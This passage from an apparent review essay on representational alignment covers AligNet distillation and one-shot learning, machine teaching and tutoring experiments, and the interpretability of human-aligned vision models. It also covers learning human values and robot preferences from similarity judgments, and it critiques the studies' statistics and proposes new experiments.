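The human judgments still helped, though the researchers describe the advantage as small. AligNet gave higher one-shot accuracy than UnAligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of model and collection. The difference was significant at the 1% level in a test that allowed for repeated measurements of the same models, so it is probably real.

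Students learned almost as well after UnAligNet, which left most of them far from people on THINGS, as they did after the training that moved them most of the way towards people. This is strong evidence that closeness to people is not the main cause of the one-shot gains.

The control measures how much the THINGS choices add to the teacher. The original SigLIP model had already learned a lot about human categories from captions that people wrote, so the control doesn't show that human knowledge is unimportant. A teacher trained on pictures alone might benefit more from the THINGS choices.

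The one-shot tests were also unlikely to show much benefit from the human judgments, because many of them require fine distinctions between birds, cars, flowers or pet breeds, while the THINGS choices are mostly about broad categories. In the gLocal experiments, broad categories gained the most and detailed classes gained little or nothing. Comparing AligNet and UnAligNet on BREEDS would be a fairer test of what human judgments contribute, but the paper compares the two only on one-shot learning and agreement with people.

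A difference between the two teachers could instead have exaggerated the effect of the judgments. The linear map changes the size of the teacher's similarities as well as their order, and larger differences between similarities produce more confident probabilities. The AligNet teacher's probabilities were fitted to people's uncertainty, while the UnAligNet teacher's confidence came from its original, unadjusted similarities. The researchers used the same student temperature in every experiment. Some of AligNet's small advantage may therefore come from better-scaled probabilities. This is plausible because, in Sucholutsky and colleagues' experiments on soft labels, labels softened by a formula did nearly as well as the best human ones.

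### What the judgments changed within categories

A follow-up experiment suggests how the human judgments could help even with fine classes. Within each ImageNet category, the researchers found the two pictures whose similarity differed most between the AligNet and UnAligNet versions of ViT-B. They then selected the 200 pairs with the largest differences. In half of these pairs, the pictures were much more similar in AligNet than in UnAligNet, and in the other half they were much less similar.

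They then asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was, ignoring appearance. The ratings correlated with the AligNet version's similarities (0.64) but not significantly with the UnAligNet version's (−0.12). Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet treated as more similar.

UnAligNet seemed to separate pictures by superficial features, such as whether they were in colour or in black and white. That would hurt one-shot learning, because if the only labelled red panda is in a colour photograph, a black-and-white photograph of another red panda has to be close to it to be classified correctly. The human judgments appear to have reduced the influence of style, even though THINGS includes no comparisons between two pictures of the same object.

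These were the most extreme disagreements in a single model, so they don't show how often such differences affect a classification. They are consistent with a small average advantage, which could arise if style mattered for only a few pictures.

### Evidence from the teacher itself

The researchers counter with results from the four BREEDS tests. When they retrained the original SigLIP-So400m on the AligNet triplets, which came from its own human-aligned version, it improved on all four, though less than any other model. A model has no outside knowledge to gain from its own similarities, so the researchers see the improvement as suggestive evidence that the human judgments contributed more than the teacher did. Some students also did better than the teacher on Entity-30, which would be hard to explain if they were only acquiring the teacher's knowledge.

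The argument is somewhat persuasive, but a model can gain from this training without learning any new facts. The triplets always contain two pictures from the same cluster, and training on them pulls such pictures together and pushes others away. That could make the broad categories in BREEDS more distinct even if the clusters came from the model's own unaligned representations. Retraining SigLIP-So400m on the UnAligNet triplets would test this. Students that beat the teacher may have combined its similarities with knowledge from their own earlier training.

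BREEDS also overlaps with AligNet's training material, because its categories and the pictures in the triplets both come from ImageNet. A student may therefore have learned that poodles belong near Dalmatians before the probe received any labels, so poodles would no longer be unfamiliar. Individual pictures may overlap too. The study lists 167,592 pictures for Entity-13, more than three times the size of ImageNet's validation set, so many of the test pictures probably came from the same training set as the triplets. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the ImageNet classifiers had already trained on those pictures and still improved. But the BREEDS results partly measure how well AligNet organised pictures it had already used.

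### Starting from nothing, and starting from a stronger model

The researchers also trained a ViT-B from random weights using only the AligNet triplets. It agreed with people on THINGS almost as often as the other students did. It matched those students on Entity-13 and Entity-30 and did slightly worse on the other two BREEDS tests. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size.

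So a model can be very human-like and generalise well across broad categories, yet learn detailed classes much less well than a model with richer earlier training. This comparison is close to the test that Mehta and Bonner's coarsely trained networks would allow, and it is evidence against the claim that high alignment is enough for learning from few examples. Still, 27% accuracy is far better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the model learned a good deal from the triplets about the pictures as well as about broad groups.

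Stronger models gained less from AligNet. CLIP generally benefited more than SigLIP, and SigLIP more than its successor, SigLIP2. SigLIP2 still improved in most tests of few-shot learning and distribution shift, but the effect on variants of ImageNet was negligible or harmful.

The gains may shrink because students mainly absorb the teacher's knowledge, and a strong student has less to learn from it. Or stronger models may already have the broad structure that AligNet adds. The second explanation fits SigLIP badly, since the original SigLIP agreed with people on only 43% of THINGS triplets and moved a long way towards them. The researchers suggest using the largest SigLIP2 model as a better teacher. If SigLIP2 students then improved much more, the original gains would more likely have come from the quality of the teacher.

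### Which triplets to use

Students that learned from randomly chosen triplets had consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy than those that learned from triplets based on clusters. Random triplets rarely include two closely related pictures. With 500 clusters of equal size, only about 0.6% of random triplets would contain two pictures from the same cluster. Students trained on them therefore learn mostly broad distinctions, such as whether a lorry is more like a banana or a cat, and little about what makes two pictures of cats belong together.

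Triplets based on ImageNet's own labels, with two pictures from one class and one from another, worked as well as those based on clusters. Ordinary category labels could therefore be used to choose which comparisons to make. But the human-aligned teacher still supplied the probabilities, so this test doesn't show that labels could replace the human judgments altogether.

### Would a dictionary do as well?

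If the benefit comes from knowing that dogs and fish are both animals, that knowledge could also come from WordNet instead of psychologists' experiments. WordNet is a database of English words that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so every ImageNet picture already has a place in that hierarchy.

*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether such a hierarchy helps a model generalise to pictures unlike those it was trained on. The researchers trained linear probes with soft labels, which give some credit to classes near the correct one in the hierarchy. Mistaking a poodle for a Dalmatian, for example, would count as a smaller error than mistaking it for a lorry. Labels based on WordNet improved generalisation, and so did labels based on hierarchies built by clustering models' own representations, but by less.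 The closer a model's hierarchy was to WordNet's, the more useful its labels were.

The results suggest that a sensible hierarchy can help without any similarity judgments, and that its quality matters. They don't show that WordNet would match AligNet, because *LCA-on-the-Line* tested neither human judgments nor one-shot learning.

Similarity judgments aren't necessary to make a model human-like either. Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes matched people's THINGS judgments better than one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, though not as well as one trained on eight classes derived from CLIP. The researchers saw similar trends with WordNet's broad categories.

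The classes did have to be meaningful. When Mehta and Bonner divided pictures by low-level properties such as brightness and contrast, networks trained on those classes resembled high-level visual areas of the brain less than an untrained network did. Their study measured resemblance to people and brains, not few-shot learning. They acknowledge that a few broad distinctions are not enough for recognising many detailed categories, and propose teaching a network the broad categories first and then the finer ones.

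People also built WordNet, so a good result for it would still rely on human knowledge. It would show that explicit knowledge of categories is enough, without the finer detail in people's similarity judgments. The two can differ, as when people find whales and sharks alike although WordNet puts them in separate categories. WordNet also doesn't record that people find some pairs of animals much more alike than other pairs the same distance apart in its hierarchy, or that people are unsure about some comparisons.

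### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No other group appears to have repeated AligNet's one-shot tests or its comparison with an unaligned teacher. That comparison provides the most direct evidence on whether human judgments improve learning.

A better test would use several teachers that differ only in the source of their similarities. Each would start from the same model and add a linear map fitted to odd-one-out choices among the same 1,854 THINGS objects. One teacher would use people's choices. Another would use choices derived from WordNet, where the odd one out is the object farthest from the other two in the hierarchy.

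A third teacher would use human choices with the objects shuffled within each broad category. The hammer might take the saw's place and the lemon the grape's, but tools would still be close to tools and fruits to fruits. This removes only what people know about individual objects, so it is a much fairer comparison than the reversed choices in the gLocal study.

The table shows how students of each teacher should compare with students of the unaligned teacher under three explanations.

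| Source of the similarities | People's detailed judgments help | Any sensible broad grouping helps | The teacher's existing knowledge does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | Largest gain | Gain | Little or no gain |
| WordNet | Smaller gain | Similar gain | Little or no gain |
| Human choices shuffled within categories | Smaller gain | Similar gain | Little or no gain |

All the students would need to see the same triplets, so that differences between clusters couldn't affect the result. The researchers would also have to scale the teachers' probabilities to the same average uncertainty, or a teacher could appear better just because its answers were less overconfident.

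The captions SigLIP learned from may already have supplied most of what the human judgments could add. Repeating the experiment with a teacher trained only on pictures would test this. If the captions did supply it, the judgments should help that teacher's students more than they helped SigLIP's.

The tests should include broad categories, detailed classes and material that people don't normally sort, such as microscope images of cells. None of the images should come from ImageNet. If human judgments help because they match the categories people use, the gain should be largest on the broad categories and disappear on the cell images. An equal gain on all three would suggest a more general effect of the training.

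Researchers could also vary how far the teacher moves towards people. If W is the fitted map, I is the map that changes nothing and c sets the overall scale, they could use

(1 − t)cI + tW

and increase t from 0 to 1 in steps. If closeness to people causes faster learning, one-shot accuracy should rise steadily as t increases, at least until the map begins to damage fine distinctions. If accuracy stays flat while agreement with people rises, closeness to people isn't what helps.

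Detecting a small effect takes many repetitions, because one-shot accuracy depends heavily on which example the learner happens to get. Suppose the human judgments add half a point, and the difference between two matched runs typically varies by two points. An experiment would then need about 125 independent pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The 110 comparisons between AligNet and UnAligNet amount to fewer than 110 independent pairs, since they reuse the same models and collections. AligNet's training code, triplets and retrained models are publicly available, so another group could run most of this experiment without collecting new human judgments.

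## Teaching between people and machines

In most of the few-shot tests so far, the learner received randomly chosen examples. A teacher who chooses the examples has to anticipate how the student will generalise from them, and may get this wrong if the two group things differently. Representational alignment therefore matters for choosing examples as well as for learning from them. The teacher in this section decides which objects to show, unlike in Sucholutsky and Griffiths's communication game, where the teacher only answers comparisons about an object.

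### How a true label can mislead

Suppose a student has to sort nine beetles into three species. The table shows how the student arranges them, with similar beetles close together. The student doesn't know the species and gives each beetle the label of the nearest beetle the teacher has labelled.

| Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

Carol, who arranges the beetles in the same way, labels beetles 2, 5 and 8, the middle one of each species. Every other beetle is then nearest to a labelled one of its own species, so the student gets all six right.

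Dan also knows every species, but he sees the columns in a different order: 2, 1, 3, then 4, 6, 5, then 8, 7, 9. He labels 1, 6 and 7 because they are in the middle for him, and these labels would work perfectly for a student who shared his arrangement. This student gets only 2, 5 and 8 right, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though all of Dan's labels are true. Beetles 3 and 9 are next to 6 and take its label, and 4 lies between 1 and 7, which belong to the other two species.

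Suppose Carol shows the same three beetles but mistakenly labels 8 as species B. The student then gets 7 and 9 wrong and the other four right. Carol mislabelled one of her three examples and still taught better than Dan, who made no mistakes.

### Closeness to the student against knowledge of the answers

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* tests this trade-off on larger grids. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, who ran the study, later named the setup GRADE in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2025). The simulated teacher labels one object near the centre of each class, and the simulated student copies the nearest label. To lower alignment, the researchers swapped objects at random in the teacher's arrangement. They measured alignment as the correlation between the distances in the teacher's arrangement and those in the student's, which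 is 0.37 for Dan. They varied knowledge separately by giving some teachers wrong beliefs about the labels.

When teachers had the same error rate, simulated students did better with a more aligned teacher, unless errors were very frequent. Some error-prone teachers with high alignment got better results than more accurate teachers with low alignment.

The experiments with people are more informative, because a student programmed to copy the nearest label could hardly have behaved otherwise. Each of 480 people saw a grid with one labelled example per class and sorted the remaining items into the classes. Some saw a 6 × 6 grid of blank cells, where position was the only clue. Others saw a 7 × 7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged by the two main ways in which their bodies varied. The classes were either the four quarters of the grid or its columns. Each combination of grid and classes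 had six teachers with different levels of alignment, and 20 people learned from each teacher.

The table gives the correlation between a teacher's alignment and the average accuracy of the people who learned from that teacher.

| Grid | Classes are quarters | Classes are columns | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Dinosaurs | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Only the correlations of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.63 are statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation based on six teachers has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on blank grids and 1.4 points on dinosaurs for each 0.1 increase in alignment. At that rate, accuracy would be about 7 to 10 points higher with a teacher whose alignment is 0.8 than with one at 0.3.

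Because the researchers set each teacher's alignment, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of existing models. But the score compares the teacher's grid with the grid on the screen, and the researchers did not measure how similar participants found the dinosaurs. Random swaps also produce a muddled teacher, whereas a trained AI model usually has an orderly arrangement that differs from people's.

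When the classes were columns, several people filled the grid with repeating, tile-like patterns instead of copying the nearest label. A teacher and a student can therefore represent objects similarly and still draw different conclusions from the same examples.

The evidence from people is weaker on the trade-off between a teacher's alignment and knowledge, because every participant saw correct labels. The researchers simulated teachers' errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and re-marking participants' work. They report that a teacher with an alignment of 0.3 who makes no errors gets similar results to a teacher with an alignment of 0.8 who is wrong 40% of the time. This can't hold in general, because the extra alignment adds about 10 points on average on blank grids, but on a four-class task, re-marking with 40% of the answers changed would lower a score of 70% by about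 24 points.

### One teacher for many students

Students also differ, so no teacher can match them all. In simulations on the 6 × 6 grid, the researchers created schools of 1,000 students and 30 teachers with varied arrangements. The teachers' error rates ranged from 0 to 50%. The table compares ways of assigning students to teachers. Students pass if they label at least 45% of the grid correctly, and guessing gives about 17%.

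| Assignment | Average accuracy | Students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 9% |
| Everyone gets the most accurate teacher | 39% | 20% |
| Matched by alignment and error rate | 39% | 23% |
| Best possible | 49% | 54% |

Taking alignment into account when assigning teachers did little better than giving every student the most accurate teacher. The benefit went mainly to the top tenth of students, who averaged 61% instead of 57%. The best possible assignment did far better, so the choice of teacher matters a great deal, but an overall alignment score is a poor way to make it. One likely reason is that the score averages over all pairs of objects, while a student's result depends heavily on the few objects the teacher labels.

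The researchers also simulated a teacher that tries 100 sets of examples on models of its students and keeps the set with the best average result. Moving the worst-served students to this teacher raised their accuracy by up to 10 points. But average accuracy fell as classes grew, because one set of examples had to suit more arrangements. A teacher with no wrong beliefs could teach a group of 50 similar students before results got worse, while a teacher with wrong beliefs could teach fewer. No people took part in these classroom experiments.

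### How people choose examples

When a person teaches a machine with examples, the machine has to work out what the person meant by them. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) notes that people may not choose the best examples, but that immediate feedback lets them discover which ones help the machine. A machine could also use the fact that someone chose the examples to be helpful. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) pursues this idea with an experiment in which online workers taught a rule about text by inventing strings that did or didn't fit it.

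In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to choose pictures that would teach trainees about invented creatures. Each category ranged from one creature to a very different one, with gradual blends in between. When people could choose only one picture, they most often chose the midpoint (26% of trials), but they chose each of the two extremes in 12.5% of trials. A machine that treated every single example as typical would therefore be wrong at least a quarter of the time. With two pictures, people most often chose both extremes, and with three they most often chose both extremes and the midpoint.

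Qiu and colleagues then looked for a rule that would reproduce these choices from the similarities in a vision model. Picking the most typical creatures worked badly, because it gives several near-copies from the middle. A better rule was to pick the set S with the highest value of

Σ max sim(i, j), summed over every creature i, where j is the member of S most similar to i

This favours sets in which every creature has a close match. Adding a preference for examples that differ from one another improved some predictions.

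On average, the rules predicted people's choices better with similarities from a transformer than from an older type of network, but the advantage wasn't consistent. With the rule above, the two networks predicted how widely people spread their examples almost equally well. When the rule included the preference for variety, only the older network reproduced the most popular choice for one, two and three pictures. This inconsistency weakens the case that a machine needs suitable representations to anticipate human teaching. The experiment also can't show whether a more human-like machine would learn more from human teachers, because it compared existing networks without manipulating their alignment, and nobody learned from the chosen pictures.

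### Many categories from few examples

With soft labels, a teacher can convey more classes than there are examples. Suppose two creatures lie at opposite ends of a line. The teacher labels the left one 60% A and 40% B, and the right one 40% B and 60% C. A student who blends the labels according to distance gives the midpoint 30% A, 40% B and 30% C. The student therefore assigns the middle third of the line to B, although neither example was mainly B. This works only if the student agrees with the teacher about what lies between the two examples.

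Sucholutsky, Zhao and Griffiths report in *Using Compositionality to Learn Many Categories from Few Examples* that people have learned three categories from two examples with soft labels. But people find soft labels hard to interpret and produce. For example, few would describe a husky as 60% dog, 35% wolf and 5% white fox.

The three researchers therefore tried descriptions built from features. They showed people pictures of four aliens, each with scores on eight features labelled only A to H. Participants had to work out that one feature was the number of arms, for example, and another the length of the antennae. They then matched 22 pictures, 18 of them new, to written descriptions. A description might say that an alien resembled Alien 1 but had a high E and a low F. A control group got the same pictures and descriptions but no scores for the first four aliens.

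Among the 88 people in the analysis, those with the scores matched 70% of the aliens correctly, compared with 40% for the control group. The difference was largest for new aliens described by comparison with a known one, where accuracy was about 60% for people with the scores and about 10% for the control group. People who worked out more of the features also did better, and the number of features they worked out accounted for 69% of the variation in accuracy within the group that had the scores.

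The result is less extreme than "22 categories from 4 examples" suggests, because the other 18 categories came with descriptions and people could consult their notes throughout. It still shows that a short description can convey a lot when teacher and student share the features it refers to. No AI model took part. For people to teach a machine this way, the machine would need features that people can name.

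### Using a human-like model to train people's eyes

Computers have chosen pictures for human learners for at least a decade. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) describes a system that updates its estimate of the student's ability after each picture. In *L-WISE* (2024), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues tested whether a model closer to human perception can improve on randomly chosen pictures. They used networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, because changes to a picture that affect how these networks classify it tend to affect how people classify it too.

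The network estimates how hard each picture is for people. It also alters pictures slightly to strengthen the features of the correct category. Learners start with easy, altered pictures and move on to ordinary ones. The final test uses unaltered pictures chosen at random.

This training raised people's accuracy from 47% to 60% on four species of moth and from 38% to 47% on four kinds of skin lesion, where guessing gives 25%. On images of colon tissue, it increased the margin above guessing by a third. Training also took 20–23% less time. The experiments involved 521 people, with about 30 in most groups.

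The control group saw unaltered pictures in random order, so the comparison shows that the method works but not that human-likeness is the reason. Two other tests help address that question. When people saw familiar animals for 17 milliseconds, alterations by the attack-resistant network raised their accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%, while alterations by an ordinary version of the network had a negligible effect. Versions from an early stage of the attack-resistant training also predicted which pictures people find hard, even though they classified pictures less accurately than later versions. This fits the idea that a network can be close to the people it teaches without being the most accurate classifier.

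Still, both tests measured how people recognise familiar animals, not how they learn new categories. Training a network to resist attacks also changes it in ways other than making it more like people. A stronger test would teach new categories to two groups of people, one with pictures from the ordinary network and the other with pictures from the attack-resistant one.

### Modelling the student instead of resembling the student

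A tutor may not need to see the world as a student does if it can work out how the student sees it. The chemist could teach the alchemist well by remembering that alchemists group metals by colour. After showing that gold survives nitric acid, the chemist would immediately show that brass dissolves, so that the alchemist doesn't assume all yellow metals survive it.

Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, built a tutor called AToM that starts with a list of mistaken beliefs a student might hold. For example, a student who says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5 is probably keeping the common denominator, as when adding fractions. AToM finds the belief that best explains the student's answers so far and picks the example that should do most to correct it. With simulated students, it taught almost as well as a tutor that was given the student's mistaken belief at the start.

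The researchers also gave people a partly wrong hint about a mystery function, then ten minutes to work out what it did. In 330 sessions, people learned faster from examples chosen by AToM or by the language model GPT-4 than from random ones. The gain came from people whose hint was wrong about when the function gives an answer, rather than about how it calculates one.

AToM correctly identified which kind of wrong hint a person had received 71% of the time. GPT-4 did so 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet it taught about as well. Its success therefore can't have come mainly from diagnosing individual students. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 may have learned what people generally find easy, since it tended to start with small numbers. If so, GPT-4 is a poor example of a system that teaches well by modelling its student instead of resembling them, because what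 helped was knowledge of people in general.

A much larger trial shows that even a simple model of each student can help. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 770 students who took a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All had the same chatbot tutor, but half got a fixed sequence of practice problems and half got problems chosen to suit them. For each student, the system estimated a starting level, a highest attainable level and a learning speed, based partly on a language model's analysis of the student's chats and attempted solutions. It then chose the next problem from four difficulty levels.

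Students with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gain came from greater engagement. The researchers neither measured nor changed how closely the tutor's representations matched the students'. Three numbers about a student's progress also don't measure how that student organises programming concepts.

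Research on tutoring in general doesn't settle the matter. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, conclude that tutors based on language models can improve learning, but that the effect depends on how the tutors teach, how engaged the learner is and how researchers measure learning. They found much less evidence on tutoring that adapts to the individual, and especially on whether learning lasts or carries over to new problems.

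People who think alignment helps can reply that a good enough model of a student is a human-like representation. To predict how someone will generalise from one beetle to another, a tutor needs to know which beetles that person finds similar. In the classroom simulations, the teacher that planned around its students had their exact arrangements from the start. AToM had a list of the possible mistakes, which the researchers had planted. A real tutor would have to discover all this from a student's answers. A representation fitted to many people's similarity judgments gives the tutor a reasonable first guess before the student answers anything.

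The reply is convincing for new students and for material that people learn by resemblance, such as moths or skin lesions. It is weaker for fractions or programming, where a list of common mistakes may be enough. It also shows only that a tutor needs access to a human-like representation, which it need not use for everything. A medical model could keep the fine distinctions it needs for diagnosis and use a separate, more human-like representation to choose examples for a student.

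An experiment could separate the effect of a human-like representation from the effect of modelling the individual student by giving people four kinds of tutor, with or without each feature. If the tutors with human-like representations teach better only during the first few examples, before the others have learned about their students, the representation mainly helps at the start. If they continue to teach better after that, modelling the student doesn't fully substitute for a human-like representation.

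## Whether people find human-aligned models easier to understand and instruct

People who work with a model also need to anticipate what it will do and tell it what they want. Shared representations could help with both. If a model groups things the way a person does, the person can guess how it will treat a new case, and one correction should carry over to the other cases the person had in mind.

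### Predicting where a feature will respond

Colin and colleagues asked people to predict where a model would detect a feature. They compared two classifiers trained on labelled pictures, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, and used a sparse autoencoder to extract thousands of features from each model. For each of 559 groups of ImageNet classes, they took one picture and kept the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of it, which gave 1,677 trials per model.

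In each trial, a participant saw a synthetic image that strongly activates one feature, nine photographs that also activate it, and heatmaps showing where it responds in each photograph. The participant then clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. A click where the response is average for that photograph scores 50%, and a click on the strongest response scores 100%. For example, if the average response is stronger than the response at 70% of the spots, a click on a spot with a stronger response than 85% of them scores 75%, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

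In earlier tests, people chose which of two new pictures would activate a feature. When Colin and colleagues repeated such a test with almost uninformative examples, people chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, though guessing would give 50%. A clicking test avoids this problem because it has no wrong picture to eliminate.

In a second test, participants described features in their own words. The researchers scored how well each description matched the pictures and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. Across both tests, they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

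The table shows the median click scores, along with the models' agreement with human judgments as given by Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Click score | Agreement on THINGS (coarse) | Agreement on NIGHTS (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 47.5% | 85.2% |
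| CLIP | 79.7% | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 40.8% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 41.9% | 86.8% |

Coarse agreement correlated with click scores (0.84, as described earlier) and with both measures of people's descriptions (0.85 each). But the link with click scores is less secure than 0.84 suggests. The paper describes that figure as a rank correlation, but the scores in the table give it only as an ordinary Pearson correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, below the roughly 0.89 needed for significance at the 5% level with six models. With coarse triplets from the Levels dataset, the correlation was 0.71, which isn't significant either.

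Finding no link between fine agreement and click scores is also weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the six models varied little in fine agreement. They all agreed with people on 83.5–87.8% of NIGHTS triplets.

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy weren't easier to understand, as measured by click scores (correlation −0.48, not significant). The best predictor of click scores was how concentrated a feature's response is within the picture (0.91). A feature that responds only to a turtle's shell is easier to locate than one that responds faintly to the whole pond. Coarse alignment may therefore accompany understandable features without causing them.

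Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score. Asking people whether they find a model easy to understand could therefore give the wrong answer.

### Making a model easier to understand by training it

*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the click test to compare DINOv2 with DINOv3 and with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had further trained on NIGHTS judgments to increase its alignment. The analysis covered 119 people.

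| Model | Agreement on NIGHTS | Click score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 86.8% | 77.0% |

The version trained on human judgments was significantly easier to understand than the other two. The two versions of DINOv2 differ only in this extra training, so comparing them gives better evidence that the training caused the difference than comparing unrelated models would.

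The result seems to conflict with the six-model comparison, because NIGHTS contains fine judgments, which didn't predict click scores there. One explanation is that the training raised agreement on NIGHTS far above the narrow range of the six models. Another is that the training made features more concentrated, which Colin and colleagues noticed. In that case, people may have clicked more accurately because the features covered smaller areas, whether or not they were more human-like. The study didn't include a version of DINOv2 with the same amount of training on triplets from a non-human source, which would help to separate these explanations.

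Models can also learn features that people find easy to understand without training on human judgments. The ordinary classifier ViT-B scored 86.0% on the click test and had an ImageNet accuracy of 78.9%, so it was about as easy to understand as the NIGHTS version of DINOv2 and slightly more accurate.

Someone who knows where a feature responds may still not know when the model will be wrong, which matters more to a person relying on its answers. The AligNet study compared models' uncertainty with human response times, but it also didn't test whether people could predict a model's errors.

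### Learning human values from fewer mistakes

A model that learns someone's values by trial and error should make as few harmful choices as possible along the way. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give the example of a household robot that gets a penalty for stealing candy. Ideally, the robot would then avoid everything its owner considers similar to stealing, without having to try each thing first.

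To test whether human-like similarities help with this, they wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." In one survey, 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. In another, 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people per scale.

The learner was a simple program that got a fixed table of similarities between the actions from one of 20 language models. It predicted the score of an action x as

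Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

where k is the similarity in the table, xᵢ is an action it has already tried, and αᵢ is a weight fitted to the scores so far. A low score for one action therefore lowers the prediction for everything the table treats as similar. Suppose a table based on wording puts refusing to pay a taxi driver close to refusing to buy a jacket without a hood. A penalty for cheating the driver would then make the program avoid a harmless shopping decision, while leaving it free to steal from a shopkeeper.

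The program first learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds. In each round, it chose one of ten actions and received that action's average human rating, with a little noise added. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

On these new actions, programs with more human-like tables usually chose better. The correlation between a table's alignment with people and the average score was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability, but −0.24 for the difficulty of an action. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the individual, so there is less of a shared human view to match.

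The evidence that alignment makes learning safer is mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices (actions rated below 50) while learning. Wynn and colleagues report that these were mostly actions rated just below 50, and that the same programs made far fewer very bad choices.

The paper also seems to overstate the statistical significance of its results. It treats correlations as small as 0.13 as highly significant, but a correlation across 20 independent models needs to reach about 0.45 to be significant. The tests probably counted each model's 100 runs as separate evidence.

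To better test whether human-likeness caused the improvement, the researchers blended each model's table with the human one in increasing proportions. For every model, performance improved on all measures as the table became more human-like. But blending gave the program human ratings of the same actions the researchers tested it on, including the 25 it had never tried. A developer would rarely have such ratings for every action a system might take.

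Another control replaced the human similarities with ones based on the length of each description. When the program had to learn morality, it made about 18 bad choices in 1,000 on new actions with the human table and 438 with the length table. When it had to learn length instead, it made more bad choices during learning with the human table (72) than with the length table (31). Human-like similarities therefore helped with human values but not with an arbitrary goal, as the task-dependent view predicts.

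The advantage may matter less for modern chatbots. When nine language models played the same game in text, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between alignment and score was only 0.10. Similarity ratings from two of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, correlated only about 0.4 with people's. The models had probably learned common moral judgments in training, before they played the game. Human-like representations might still help a system learn one person's unusual preferences, but the experiment couldn't show this because it used average ratings instead of feedback from individual users.

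### Robots that ask which movements are alike

Preferences also vary with the situation. Someone may want a robot to carry a full mug of coffee well away from a laptop but not mind if the mug is empty. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that robots should explicitly learn which aspects of a task people care about, because people are the final judges of how well a robot does.

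In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a robot learns those aspects by showing people three movements and asking which two are most alike. Let P₁ and P₂ be the two that a person picks and N the third. The training loss is

max(0, d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α) + max(0, d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α)

where d is the squared distance between two movements in the robot's representation and α is a margin, like the 0.05 in the training on NIGHTS. If α is 1, d(P₁, P₂) is 1, d(P₁, N) is 1.5 and d(P₂, N) is 3, the loss is 0.5. The robot can then use the representation to learn what different people want, from their choices between pairs of movements.

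The researchers first tested this with simulated people who cared about four features, such as the height of the robot's hand above the table. The robot arm's input had 2,037 numbers. The robot learned new preferences better from 1,000 similarity answers than from 1,000 answers about which movement someone preferred. A similarity answer can reflect everything a person notices, including things that don't affect their current preference. For example, the robot can't learn about laptops from the preferences of someone who always wants the mug low.

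But with only 100 similarity answers, the method did no better on the robot arm than an untrained network. Similarity questions therefore save effort only if many users or tasks share the result. For example, if 1,000 answers later saved each user 50 questions about preferences, the questions saved would equal the questions answered after 20 users.

Ten people then tested the method with the simulated arm. Each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 questions about a particular preference, such as keeping the mug high because there is smoke in the kitchen. The learned representation was about twice as good as an untrained one at predicting the two features that mattered, and it also predicted people's preferences better. It worked about as well for a person when the researchers trained it without that person's similarity answers.

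The gain was much smaller than in the simulations, and some participants found movements hard to compare when both features differed. The researchers also told participants which two features to consider, which may have made their judgments more alike than usual. The only baseline in this part was an untrained network, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions work better than preference questions with real people.

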